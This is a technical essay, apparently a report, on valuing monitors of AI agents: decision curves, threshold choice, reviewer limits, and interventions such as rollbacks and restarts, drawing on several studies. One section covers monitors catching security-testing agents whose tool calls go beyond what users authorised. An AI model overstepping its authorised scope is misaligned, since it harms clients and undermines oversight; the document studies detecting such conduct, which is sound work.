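A decision curve plots net benefit against t, next to lines for treating everyone and treating no one. It suits doctors or patients who weigh the harms differently but face the same prevalence. The developer of an agent monitor often has the reverse problem, knowing the costs roughly but not the fault rate. In *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) assume that the test data contain the same share of positive cases as real use. That is reasonable for a representative sample of health records but not for a test set that someone assembled. If the company drew a decision curve from its own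 half-faulty test set, the net benefit at t = 2% would be 0.49 for reviewing everything and 0.45 for the monitor, so it would hire reviewers. At a real fault rate of 1%, reviewing everything has a net benefit of about −0.01, which is worse than reviewing nothing. Rousson and Zumbrunn show that the method can be modified slightly to work for samples that don't reveal the true prevalence, but the developer then needs a fault rate from another source.

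Millard and colleagues also warn against comparing or averaging net benefit across thresholds without further assumptions. The formula sets the value of a true positive to 1 at every threshold t, although a true positive may be worth far more to one doctor than to another. The area under a decision curve is therefore not a sound overall score for a monitor. But at any single threshold, net benefit ranks monitors correctly for the relative weight of false and true positives which that threshold represents.

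The method also assumes that scores are calibrated, meaning that 20% of the cases with a score of 0.2 are positive. *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* describes two models for predicting prostate cancer, with AUROCs of 0.67 and 0.61. The first ranked patients better but was somewhat miscalibrated, so a doctor couldn't choose between the models from their AUROCs alone.

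### Choosing the threshold

The company can also change the score at which its monitor raises an alarm. Suppose it has tested four thresholds and has used the third so far. The last three columns show the monthly gain at different fault rates.

| Threshold | TPR | FPR | π = 0.1% | π = 1% | π = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very strict | 40% | 0.1% | $1,400 | $19,400 | $199,400 |
| Strict | 70% | 1% | $2,000 | $33,500 | $348,600 |
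| Current | 90% | 5% | −$1,000 | $39,600 | $445,000 |
| Loose | 97% | 20% | −$15,600 | $28,200 | $466,500 |

At a fault rate of 0.1%, the strict threshold turns a loss into a gain of $2,000 a month, even though it catches seven faults instead of nine. At 10%, the company should loosen the threshold.

The general rule comes from considering a small change. If the company lowers the threshold slightly, the TPR rises by ΔTPR, which is worth π·b·ΔTPR per session, and the FPR rises by ΔFPR, which costs (1−π)·c·ΔFPR. It should keep lowering the threshold until the two amounts are equal, which happens when

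ΔTPR/ΔFPR = ((1−π)/π) · (c/b)

The left side is the slope of the ROC curve, which plots the TPR against the FPR at every threshold. Rousson and Zumbrunn give the same condition in terms of t. With the company's costs, the required slope is about 20 at a fault rate of 0.1%, 2 at 1% and 0.18 at 10%. Moving from the strict to the current threshold raises the TPR by 20 percentage points and the FPR by 4, a slope of 5, so the move is worthwhile only if the fault rate exceeds 0.4%.

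Not deploying the monitor is equivalent to using the strictest possible threshold, where both rates are zero, except that it also saves the running cost, and reviewing every session is equivalent to using the loosest, where both are 100%. With four thresholds available, the monitor is the company's best option at fault rates from 0.03% to about 35%, compared with 0.12% to 15.9% when it had only one. A developer who finds that a monitor isn't worth deploying should therefore try a stricter threshold before abandoning it.

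Developers often choose the threshold that maximises TPR − FPR, the Youden index. This amounts to requiring a slope of 1, which is right for the company only if its fault rate is 2%. Rousson and Zumbrunn tested such a cut-off on data from 4,658 people, 30% of whom had died of coronary heart disease within 30 years. The index was highest when the cut-off was a model-predicted risk of 0.306. The net benefit of using this cut-off quickly fell below that of treating everyone or no one as the doctor's own threshold moved away from 0.306.

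If the monitor's scores are calibrated for real use, the developer can skip the ROC curve and raise an alarm whenever the score exceeds c/(b+c). By this rule, Vasudev and colleagues' threshold of 0.6 would suit a developer who loses 1.5 times as much from a false alarm as they gain from a true one. But calibration depends on the fault rate. If the company calibrated its monitor on the half-faulty test set, a score of 0.66 would correspond to odds of a fault of about 2 to 1 there. At a real fault rate of 1%, the same score corresponds to odds of about 2 to 99, the point where opening the session becomes worthwhile. The right threshold on the test set's scale would therefore be 0.66 at a fault rate of 1% and 0.95 at 0.1%, rather than the 0.02 given by the formula.

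### Cost curves

A developer who doesn't know the fault rate can plot each option's expected cost against it, as Drummond and Holte (2006) proposed in *Cost Curves*. Each monitor with a fixed threshold is a straight line, because its expected cost is an average of its costs on sound and faulty sessions, weighted by the fault rate. For the company, let the cost be the shortfall from a free and perfect monitor. Leaving the agent unchecked costs nothing if there are no faults and $500 per session if every session is faulty. Reviewing everything costs $10 per session if there are no faults and nothing if every session is faulty. The monitor's cost rises from $0.55 to $50.05 per session over the same range. The best option at any fault rate is the one with the lowest line. The monitor's line is lowest between 0.12% and 15.9%, the two limits calculated above, where it crosses the other two lines.

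Drummond and Holte's own version needs only the ratio of the costs. They multiply the probability of each class by the cost of getting it wrong and rescale both axes to run from 0 to 1. The monitor's line then starts at its FPR and ends at its miss rate. This version leaves out the monitor's running cost and doesn't show how many dollars are at stake.

Plotting the do-nothing and review-everything lines makes it easy to see when a monitor does worse than both. Drummond and Holte approximately reproduced part of an earlier comparison of learning methods that had tested classifiers at four cost ratios. The classifiers they trained by duplicating examples of one class were useful at only two of those ratios. At the other two, putting every case in the same class would have had a lower misclassification cost.

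If a monitor has several thresholds, each adds a line, and the lowest line at each point forms part of what Drummond and Holte call the lower envelope. Millard and colleagues point out that this envelope is an optimistic estimate, because a developer may not be able to pick the best threshold at every point. The company would need to know the fault rate to pick it.

### ScopeJudge's two settings

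Caldwell and colleagues recommend two settings for a real monitoring task. The agents they studied do offensive security work, attacking a client's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. A fault is a tool call that goes beyond what the user authorised, such as probing a server that the client has excluded. Five professional penetration testers labelled 4,897 calls from 100 runs and judged 7.7% of them to be faults by majority vote. Caldwell and colleagues then tested eight language models as monitors, each with five different amounts of context.

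The context mattered a great deal. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, caught none of the violations when it saw only a general policy and the proposed call. With a TPR of zero, the break-even formula gives more than 100%, so such a monitor isn't worth running at any fault rate. When GLM-5.2 also saw the user's request, it caught 79%. The two recommended settings both include the request:

| | Cost-sensitive | High-stakes |
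|---|---|---|
| Model | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Context | Request and earlier calls | Request only |
| TPR per call | 87% | 94% |
| PPV | 50% | 39% |
| Share of calls flagged | 13.3% | 18.8% |
| Cost per 1,000 calls | $3.22 | $4.20 |

Caldwell and colleagues recommend Opus where a single violation is unacceptable and the team can handle the extra alarms. Per 1,000 calls, Opus catches about five more violations than GLM-5.2 and raises about 49 more false alarms. Under the gain formula, Opus is the better choice if catching one violation is worth more than avoiding about nine false alarms, ignoring the small difference in price.

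That ratio depends on the fault rate. The table implies an FPR of about 7.2% for GLM-5.2 and 12.5% for Opus. If both rates held at a fault rate of 1%, Opus would raise about 75 extra false alarms for each extra violation it caught. For a developer who, like the company, considers a catch worth 50 false alarms, Opus is the better choice if more than about 1.5% of calls are violations, and GLM-5.2 is better if fewer are. The fault rate in ordinary security work is probably below the 7.7% in these tasks, because the researchers designed them to tempt agents out of scope.

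The gap between the two settings is also uncertain. Caldwell and colleagues ran each setting once, and the seven-point difference in TPR comes from about 26 calls. The penetration testers disagreed on 11.9% of all calls, so some of the false alarms may be calls that experts would disagree on.

### When there are too few reviewers

The formulas so far assume that every alarm costs the same, however many there are, but a team can check only a limited number. If people checked every call that GLM-5.2 flagged, they would review six or seven per run, so 200 reviews a month would cover about 31 runs.

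Suppose the company in the invented example can review only 200 alarms a month, and that unopened alarms have no effect. At a fault rate of 1%, the current threshold produces 585 alarms, 90 of them true. If staff open 200 at random, they find about 31 faults, and the monthly gain drops from $39,550 to about $13,200. The strict threshold produces 169 alarms, 70 of them true, so staff can check them all and the company gains $33,500. Keeping the current threshold but opening the highest-scoring alarms first would produce a similar gain.

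The cap on reviews can reverse the usual advice on thresholds. At a fault rate of 10% with unlimited reviewers, the loose threshold was best. With only 200 reviews, the very strict threshold is best, because 98% of its alarms are true and staff find about 196 faults. At the current threshold, 200 random alarms would contain about 133 faults. When reviews are scarce, the monitor's value depends on how many faults its top 200 alarms contain rather than how many it could catch in total.

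For the same reason, a monitor with a higher AUROC can be worse for a small team. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, September 2026) provides an example from flight-delay prediction rather than agent monitoring. In this benchmark, coding agents were given the training code of a model that predicts which flights will leave late and told to improve it. The paper compares two of the resulting classifiers, with AUROCs of 0.7695 and 0.7471, for an imaginary team that sees a million cases a month, 1% of them positive. A false alarm costs this team $10 and a miss $100. The last two columns use those costs to compare each classifier with reviewing nothing.

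| Reviews a month | Caught, AUROC 0.7695 | Caught, AUROC 0.7471 | Net gain, AUROC 0.7695 | Net gain, AUROC 0.7471 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 562 | 603 | $11,800 | $16,300 |
| 20,000 | 1,351 | 1,287 | −$51,400 | −$58,400 |
| 100,000 | 3,714 | 3,462 | −$591,500 | −$619,200 |

The classifier with the higher AUROC catches more faults at the two larger review capacities but fewer at the smallest. AUROC counts ranking errors anywhere in the list, but a team with 5,000 reviews sees only the top 0.5%.

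Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka report only the difference between the classifiers, which favours the one with the higher AUROC by about $7,000 at 20,000 reviews and $27,700 at 100,000. But at both capacities the team would do better to review nothing. With these costs, at least 9.1% of alarms must be true for reviewing to break even, and precision is only about 7% at 20,000 reviews and under 4% at 100,000. Reviewing makes money only at the smallest of the three capacities, where the classifier with the lower AUROC is better. They call the table illustrative, partly because they selected and scored both classifiers on the same data. Still, it is a good reason to compare monitors at the number of alarms a team can check, and to include the option of checking none.

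### When people ignore alarms

A true alarm is worth something only if the person who opens it recognises the fault. Suppose staff recognise a share ρ of the true alarms they review and that every review costs $10. A recognised fault then saves $510 before the cost of its review, and the cut-off for the PPV becomes

PPV > c / (ρ·(b + c))

If staff recognise only half of the true alarms, the company's cut-off doubles to 3.9%, and the break-even fault rate rises from 0.12% to 0.25%. If they recognise 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers refused, the cut-off is 14% and the break-even rate is about 1.0%. The 13.6% figure is probably too pessimistic, since the testers were responding to ordinary permission prompts, which don't signal a problem the way an alarm does.

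More seriously, ρ may fall as faults become rarer. At a fault rate of 1%, the company's staff find a fault in about one alarm in seven. Near the break-even rate, they find a fault in about one alarm in 46, and they probably don't read the 46th as carefully as the first. Similarly, psychologists have found that people doing visual search miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Caldwell and colleagues argue that people who have to approve every tool call soon accept requests without understanding them, although they didn't measure this. The best evidence on agents is Anthropic's test, in which people caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, but Anthropic didn't vary how common those commands were.

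If reviewers' attention does depend on precision, a stricter threshold can be better even when there are enough reviewers. Suppose the company's staff recognise 50% of the true alarms at the current threshold, where 15% of alarms are true, and 80% of the true alarms at the strict threshold, where 41% of alarms are true. At a fault rate of 1%, they would find 45 faults a month at the current threshold, for a monthly gain of $16,600, and 56 at the strict one, for a monthly gain of $26,400. If staff recognised every true alarm, the current threshold would be better by about $6,000 a month.

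The company could therefore reasonably set a minimum precision well above 2%, provided it bases that minimum on a measurement of how its own staff respond. It could measure ρ by mixing sessions with known faults into the alarms that staff review, much as Anthropic did with its permission prompts, and repeating this at different levels of precision.

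## Alarms that interrupt the agent: recovered runs and disrupted runs

When staff review alarms, a false alarm takes a few minutes of their time, which the company in the invented example can price. Other monitors act on the agent itself, by undoing its last action, warning it or restarting the run. A true alarm then helps only if the agent goes on to succeed, and a false alarm can cause a run to fail that would have succeeded. The gain b and the loss c therefore depend on how the agent reacts, which a developer can learn only by running the agent both with and without the interventions.

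### Counting gains and losses in tasks

Suppose a developer runs an agent on N tasks without a monitor, and a share p of the runs fail. A fault here is a failed task, so p is the fault rate. The developer then repeats the tasks with the monitor switched on. The recovery rate, r, is the share of the pN failed tasks that now succeed, and the disruption rate, d, is the share of the (1−p)N successful tasks that now fail. Vasudev and colleagues write the change in the success rate as

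change = p·r − (1−p)·d

Setting this to zero gives the failure rate above which the interventions help:

p* = d/(r+d)

This is the general break-even rule with gains and losses counted in successful tasks instead of dollars. Let b be the probability that the agent recovers after a true alarm and c the probability that a false alarm spoils a good run. If the monitor affects only the runs on which it raises an alarm, then r = TPR·b and d = FPR·c. With these values and no running cost, π* = d/(r+d).

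Suppose the company lets its monitor roll back the agent instead of alerting staff. If a rollback rescues 20% of the failing runs it interrupts and ruins 40% of the sound runs it interrupts, r is 18%, d is 2% and the break-even failure rate is 10%. The same monitor broke even at 0.12% when staff reviewed its alarms. The rate is higher with rollbacks because the benefit of a true alarm is now half the loss from a false one, rather than 50 times that loss.

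The formula counts every success equally. That suits an agent that answers questions, but if a fault would delete a database, a developer may accept many disrupted runs to prevent one deletion.

Agents' choices are also partly random, so repeating the tasks would change some outcomes even with no monitor. These random changes produce about as many recoveries as disruptions, so they cancel out in the overall success rate, but they inflate both r and d. If a monitor had no effect, p·r would equal (1−p)·d on average, and the calculated p* would then equal the failure rate the developer had measured. A p* from one set of tasks may therefore be wrong for another set with a different failure rate.

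### One accurate monitor and three agents

Vasudev and colleagues trained a small language model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to predict failure, using 7,636 steps from agents' runs on HotPotQA and GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks that involve web browsing and tool use. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks it had not seen. It could intervene up to three times in a run of at most 15 actions. The researchers tested four variants, combining either rollbacks or warnings with either the monitor's original scores or recalibrated ones. The table gives the agents' success rates, averaged over two or three runs of each benchmark.

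| Benchmark | Agent | No monitor | Best variant | Worst variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (100 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 49.7% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 34.7% |
| GAIA (30 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | 8.9% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% | 23.3% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% | 12.2% |
| ALFWorld (202 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
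| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 13.4% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.3% |

Even with the best variant for each agent, the change in success rate ranges from −30 points (MiniMax on GAIA) to +2.8 points (Qwen on ALFWorld). No variant raised any agent's success rate on HotPotQA or GAIA, and the large losses are far greater than chance would explain. The 2.8-point gain has a one-sided p-value of 0.014, but it comes from the best of four variants, and correcting for four comparisons would raise the p-value to about 0.056. Vasudev and colleagues call the gain directional evidence.

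The losses came when the agent was interrupted in its first two steps and already had the right answer. Asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners, Qwen immediately and correctly answered "Gweilo". After three interventions, it gave the answer in Chinese characters instead of the requested English and failed the task. On HotPotQA, repeated interventions used up MiniMax's 15 actions, which raised the share of its runs that ended without an answer from 3.3% to 46.1%.

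Delaying intervention helped Qwen on HotPotQA but hurt it on ALFWorld. When the monitor could intervene only after the fifth step, Qwen scored 53% on HotPotQA, compared with 51% for the ordinary monitor in the same experiment. On ALFWorld, the same restriction on rollbacks lowered Qwen's success rate to 4.3%, below the 5.8% it achieved with no monitor.

The recovery and disruption rates can be estimated for recalibrated rollback on HotPotQA. Vasudev and colleagues calculated how many more tasks each agent would have solved if the monitor had intervened only on runs that were going to fail. That gain is the number of recoveries, and subtracting the actual change in successes from it gives the number of disruptions.

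| Agent | Failure rate | Recovered per 100 tasks | Disrupted per 100 tasks | r | d | p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 43% | 7.7 | 10.0 | 18% | 18% | 50% |
| GLM-4.7 | 30% | 4.7 | 6.3 | 16% | 9% | 36% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 36% | 4.0 | 29.5 | 11% | 46% | 81% |

The agents recover at fairly similar rates, but interruptions cause MiniMax to fail in almost half of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded. An appendix to the paper lists other counts, pooled over HotPotQA and GAIA, which are too unreliable to use because they conflict with the change in success rates. For Qwen, they include 66 recoveries and 31 disruptions, which would mean a large gain, but its success rate fell on both benchmarks.

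All three failure rates are below p*, as the formula requires when interventions do harm. This match follows from arithmetic and doesn't independently confirm the formula, since r and d come from the same runs as the losses. The formula can predict something only if the developer measures r and d on one set of runs and applies them to another.

The monitor's accuracy seems to have made little difference. With random interruptions about as frequent as the monitor's, Qwen solved 49% of the HotPotQA questions, compared with 51% with the monitor and 57% without interruptions. An experiment of this size can't reliably detect a two-point difference, but most of the loss evidently came from the interruptions themselves.

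Vasudev and colleagues attribute MiniMax's collapse partly to the number of interventions. Recalibration reduced interventions per task from 2.50 to 0.73 for GLM, but only from 2.78 to 2.71 for MiniMax. However, GLM also did well without recalibration, with a 70.3% success rate on HotPotQA when rollbacks were used. Each interruption therefore seems to harm MiniMax's performance much more than GLM's.

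They recommend instead letting two runs finish and keeping the better one. With a perfect judge, this would have raised success on HotPotQA by 7 to 11 points, compared with 4 to 8 for a monitor that interrupted only failing runs. But two runs take twice the computation, and no perfect judge is available. When their monitor chose between a successful and a failed run of the same task, it picked the successful one for 7 of 11 GLM tasks and 2 of 8 Qwen tasks.

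### The 50-task pilot

Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring the failure rate (p), recovery rate (r) and disruption rate (d) in a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before deployment. In their pilot of Qwen on 50 ALFWorld tasks, p was 89%, r was about 12% and d was about 56%, which gives a p* of 0.56/0.68, or 82%. The failure rate was above p*, so they predicted a gain, and they found one in the full evaluation on 202 tasks.

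However, the pilot contained very few successes. A baseline success rate of 10.7% means about five successes in 50 tasks, so one more failure among them would have raised d by 20 percentage points. The reported figures are consistent with three runs of the 50 tasks, in which nine of 16 successes were disrupted and 16 of 134 failures were recovered. Those counts give a 95% confidence interval for d of about 33% to 77%. The true uncertainty is larger because the 16 successes probably include repeated successes on the same few tasks.

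The pilot had 16 recoveries and nine disruptions, a net gain of seven runs in 150. If recoveries and disruptions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen about 23% of the time. The pilot was therefore weak evidence for the prediction, although the prediction turned out to be right. The gain from rollback shrank from 4.7 points in the pilot to 2.1 points for the better rollback variant on all 202 tasks.

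A pilot has the opposite problem if the agent rarely fails. With a failure rate of 2%, a 50-task pilot would contain about one failure, so the developer would learn almost nothing about r.

The paper also remarks that d/r was below 1 wherever interventions helped on ALFWorld. This is true of the run counts, since 9 disruptions divided by 16 recoveries is 0.56. But the paper defines d and r as rates, and a disruption rate of 56% divided by a recovery rate of 12% is 4.7. The mistake matters because the paper then advises against intervening when d/r exceeds 1. A developer who applied this advice to the pilot's rates would have switched off the one set of interventions that the pilot was supposed to justify. Interventions produce a net gain when recoveries outnumber disruptions, but a developer who compares the rates also has to take the failure rate into account.

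### What a restart can recover

A restart is the simplest intervention to analyse, because the agent begins again with no memory of the interrupted attempt. In *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, Jain and Vedam (2026) calculate the value of a restart using one more quantity, the probability s that a fresh attempt succeeds within the remaining budget.

A true alarm replaces a failure with an attempt that succeeds with probability s, so r = TPR·s. A false alarm replaces a success with the same attempt, which fails with probability 1−s, so d = FPR·(1−s). The change in the success rate is therefore

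change = p·TPR·s − (1−p)·FPR·(1−s)

Suppose half of all runs would fail, and the monitor has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%. It classifies 90% of runs correctly regardless of s, but the change in the success rate depends on s and simplifies to 0.5s − 0.05. If fresh attempts never succeed, using the monitor lowers the success rate by five percentage points. If they succeed 10% of the time, it has no net effect, and if they succeed 80% of the time, it raises the success rate by 35 points.

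The company's monitor has an FPR of 5%. Its break-even failure rate would be 51% if fresh attempts succeeded 5% of the time, 18% if they succeeded 20% of the time, 5.3% at 50% and 1.4% at 80%. Only a perfect monitor would achieve the maximum gain, p·s.

The formula holds for repeated attempts at one task, but averaging over different tasks can make it badly wrong. Suppose an agent always solves half of its tasks and never solves the rest. Using its average success rate of 50% for s would predict a gain of 20 points from the 90% accurate monitor. The real gain is zero, because restarting a task doesn't change whether the agent solves it. Jain and Vedam therefore compare attempts task by task.

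Their evidence comes from 194 runs on 19 issues in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. The issues are from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems with tests that check the solution. Their monitor only counted the agent's calls to its language model. An agent had 30 calls, and if it hadn't solved the issue after 16, it started again with the remaining 14.

On the first seven issues, restarting raised the success rate of GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, from 82.9% to 85.1%. The whole gain came from one of Luna's five runs on one issue. That run was still unsolved after 16 calls and later failed, while the other four had succeeded within nine, so a restart would have succeeded with an estimated probability of 4/5. The gain is therefore 1/7 × 1/5 × 4/5, or 2.29 percentage points.

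DeepSeek V4 Flash's success rate fell from 68.6% to 26.3% under the same rule. It works more slowly, and many of its successes came after the 16th call, so restarting discarded those runs and left too few calls to finish another.

Jain and Vedam then tried the rule with Luna on 12 new issues. Luna solved seven of them within 15 calls every time, so the rule never restarted those runs. On the other five, which they chose for difficulty, only one of 25 runs succeeded, on its 23rd call, and the rule would have stopped it before then. Over all 19 issues, restarting lowered the success rate by 0.21 points, with a 95% interval from −4.2 to +2.5. The difficult issues show that a high failure rate isn't enough to make restarts worthwhile, since no fresh attempt at them succeeded within 14 calls.

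They also audited 130 of the runs to see whether the data could justify restarting or not restarting for a particular issue. For each issue and model, they calculated confidence intervals at six points in the run for the chance of success with and without a restart. They would recommend an action only if the two intervals didn't overlap. Of 156 planned comparisons, 103 had at least one run still in progress, and none of those 103 led to a recommendation.

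This is mostly because each issue had only five runs. After correcting for 156 comparisons, it would take 90 failures and no successes to show that an attempt has less than a 10% chance of succeeding. A less conservative method might have settled some of the comparisons. The data pooled across issues were enough to show that the 16-call rule was bad for DeepSeek.

In a much larger study, *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about restarts from scratch. They analysed 147,002 recorded runs of coding agents on software issues and compared three policies with the same total budget: letting the run continue, restarting it when a monitor predicted failure, and restarting the same share of runs at random. Continuing solved more issues at a lower average cost than either kind of restart in 216 of 224 combinations of budget and threshold.

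A high AUROC can mislead because some issues are much harder than others, and a monitor can rank runs well just by recognising the hard ones. To remove this effect, Srinivasan and colleagues compared successful and failed runs of the same issue. After 20,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes), their monitor ranked the successful run higher 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

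With a total budget of 75,000 tokens, the monitor still beat random restarts by up to two percentage points. Almost all of that advantage came from not restarting runs on easy issues. Choosing between runs of the same issue contributed between −0.11 and +0.24 points. The researchers replayed recorded runs rather than restarting live agents, but their sample is hundreds of times larger than Jain and Vedam's.

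### Detection scores and decision value for robots

Robotics researchers have made a more direct comparison, because a simulator lets them return to the moment of an alarm and try something else. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) did this for two systems that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. They replayed saved moments 128,340 times, either letting the robot continue or having it perform a short scripted recovery, such as letting go and backing away. They counted a task as a fault if the robot had not completed it after 220 steps.

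They calculated separately what happens if an alarm stops the robot and resets the scene. Stopping a failing attempt early saves time, while a false alarm costs a reset and another attempt. They set the cost of a reset at ten times that of a typical successful attempt. The break-even FPR then depends on the odds of failure:

break-even FPR = p/(1−p) × (time cost saved per failed run) / (cost of a false alarm)

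The time saved is averaged over all failed runs, including those the monitor misses. For one of the robot systems, OpenVLA-OFT, 13.7% of attempts failed. A monitor that watched for a lack of movement caught 88% of the failures, but on average not until step 133. It would have saved time overall only with an FPR below about 1.0%. Its actual FPR was 7.3%, so each completed task took 28% more time than with no monitor. Even a detector that recognised every failing attempt at the first step would have needed an FPR below about 3% to save time.

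Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues then asked whether a developer could have told from common scores that a monitor should not be deployed. They scored 15 combinations of a monitor and a test set on five measures of detection and timing, including three versions of AUROC. Of the 75 resulting verdicts, 61 favored the monitor. However, none of the 15 combinations passed when judged by whether acting on the alarms was better overall than never intervening.

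The AUROCs were high partly because every failure ran to the 220-step limit, so run length alone identified the failures perfectly. When the researchers scored the movement monitor only on the early part of each run, its AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.64.

Comparing a monitor with random alarms is not a good enough test either. Five of the 15 combinations passed it, but a monitor deliberately reversed to raise alarms when the robot was making progress also passed on all four of its test sets.

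Some monitors did save money where failures were more common. In tests with deliberately weakened robots, a monitor that read the control system's internal activity cost less than never intervening in three of six evaluations. The largest saving came at a failure rate of 34%. By the formula, the odds of failure at that rate allow about three times as many false alarms as the odds at 13.7%. These savings probably don't contradict the zero in 15, because approval required a confidence interval that excluded zero after allowing for the small number of distinct tasks.

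Responding to the same alarms with the scripted recovery instead of a full reset cut the excess cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but still produced no clear saving in the main tests. With thresholds chosen to minimise cost, five of eight combinations of monitor and response raised no alarms on new data.

These results come from simulation, with costs that the researchers chose. The movement monitor still lost money when they valued a typical attempt at half the cost of a reset instead of a tenth, but a factory with cheap resets and expensive delays could get a different result.

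### The precision an interruption needs

If a monitor's interventions recover a share b of the mistaken steps it flags and disrupt a share c of the sound ones, the interventions help when the monitor's precision exceeds c/(b+c), the same cut-off as in the previous section. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (Theron, 2026) measured this cut-off for four language models with 7 to 15 billion parameters as they solved mathematics problems.

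The models wrote a confidence rating after each step of their solutions. Theron cut off some solutions just after the first mistake and others at the same depth with every step so far correct, then replaced the ratings with either 10% or 95% and had the models finish the solutions. A low rating acts as a warning with no explanation of what is wrong. In the figures below, the models were also told to recheck their work whenever the rating fell below 50%.

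| Model | Gain after a mistake (b) | Loss after sound steps (c) | Break-even precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 35.0 points | 9.1 points | 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.0 points | 5.8 points | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 points | 22.8 points | 59% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.5 points | 11.0 points | 81% |

The figure for Phi-4 is the least reliable, because its loss after sound steps was not statistically significant. A monitor would need a precision of about 28% for Qwen and 59% for Llama. If it had the same likelihood ratio as the company's monitor, 18, it would reach 28% precision if 2.1% of the steps it checked were mistaken, and 59% if 7.4% were. For Mistral, about 20% of the steps would have to be mistaken.

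These cut-offs are probably too low for a real monitor. Theron always placed the warning at the first mistake, while a real monitor may raise an alarm several steps late. The comparison with a 95% rating can also overstate the warning's benefit. Without the extra instructions, Llama corrected 20.8% of its mistakes after a 10% rating and 10.6% after a 95% rating, but it corrected 13.4% with its own rating left in place. If we use 13.4% as the baseline and assume the same loss after sound steps, Llama's break-even precision in this setting rises from 56% to about 64%. Theron also points out that a monitor that checks every step may interrupt sound steps before the model makes its first mistake.

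### Interventions that have worked

Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for learned alarms in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, another study of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. Their monitor, FailFast, reads the issue and the agent's last eight steps. They trained it on whether runs eventually succeeded and on how many of the previously failing tests the agent's edits had fixed so far. After an alarm, their RestartSmart method starts the same agent again with an empty conversation and offers it the edits from the stopped run, which the agent can inspect, apply or ignore.

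With a threshold chosen to stop about 25% of the runs that would have succeeded, giving the agent access to its old edits after an alarm raised the success rate of Qwen3.6-27B from 66.6% to 71.8%. Restarting from scratch after the same alarms reached only 66.8%. If the monitor hit its target, it stopped about 17 good runs in every 100 tasks. Restarts from scratch produced about as many successes as the alarms had prevented, and access to the old edits added about five more per 100 tasks.

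Srinivasan and colleagues and Jain and Vedam made the interrupted run and its replacement share one budget. Wang and colleagues gave each retry a fresh budget, which makes restarts look better in their study. At a stricter threshold, which stopped about 10% of good runs, success rose by 3 to 4 points for three agents, but they used 21% to 37% more tokens. The fresh budget can't fully explain the rise, because restarts from scratch gained almost nothing from it.

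FailFast also ignores the opening steps of a run, where the interruptions in Vasudev and colleagues' study caused harm. The new run contains no warning that could disrupt the agent. FailFast's monitor was trained on runs of the same agent on the same benchmark, so a developer with a different agent and new kinds of tasks may see smaller gains.

Leaving the edits optional may also matter. Jain and Vedam tried clearing the conversation after three invalid responses in a row, while forcing the agent to keep its edited files. This reduced the share of runs that ended with such errors from 90% to zero. But none of the 20 runs solved the issue, compared with one of 20 without the intervention, and the average cost rose by 57%. The runs covered four issues that Luna almost never solves, so the test provides little evidence about easier work. It shows, however, that an intervention can remove the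 fault a monitor detects without helping the agent finish its task.

Alarms can also save money by ending failing runs without a retry. At a threshold that stopped about 5% of good runs, FailFast saved 20.4% of the tokens used by Qwen3.6-27B. Since the agent succeeds 66.6% of the time, stopping runs early loses about 3.3 successes per 100 tasks and saves the cost of about 20 average runs. Stopping early is worthwhile only if a success is worth less than about six times the cost of an average run. For an agent that fixes software for paying customers, a success is probably worth much more than that.

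A developer can also train the monitor to predict the effect of intervening instead of the risk of failure. Two runs may be equally likely to fail even if an intervention would help only one of them. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed agents' runs from the same point with different actions and trained a model on which action turned out best. On ALFWorld, this reduced the average loss, measured relative to always choosing the best action, from 0.51 to 0.09 with the same inputs and type of model. The improvement was small on two reasoning benchmarks.

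## Why a monitor's test results may not hold in real use

The formulas in the previous sections apply a monitor's TPR and FPR from a test to real traffic. That works if only the fault rate differs between the test and real use. If the faults or the sound sessions also differ in kind, the TPR and FPR change too, and the developer has to measure them again.

### When only the fault rate differs

When only the fault rate changes, statisticians call the change label shift. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia outbreak, in which more patients have pneumonia but the disease looks the same on an X-ray. For an agent monitor, let x be what the monitor reads and y be whether the session contains a fault. The fault rate p(y) changes, but p(x|y), the distribution of x among faulty sessions and among sound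 ones, stays the same.

The TPR and FPR then carry over from the test to real use. A fault can affect the alarm only through x, so if faulty sessions produce the same distribution of x in both settings, the same share of them reaches the threshold. That share is the TPR. The same argument applies to sound sessions and the FPR. The developer can therefore put the real fault rate into the PPV formula and keep the TPR and FPR measured in the test.

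This would hold in the invented example if the company's staff had drawn both halves of the test set at random from real sessions and kept more of the faulty ones. It is much less likely to hold if they wrote the faults themselves.

### When the sessions themselves differ

Medical researchers call the other kind of change the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) defines it as variation in a test's performance between settings or groups of patients, and traces the idea to a 1978 paper by Ransohoff and Feinstein.

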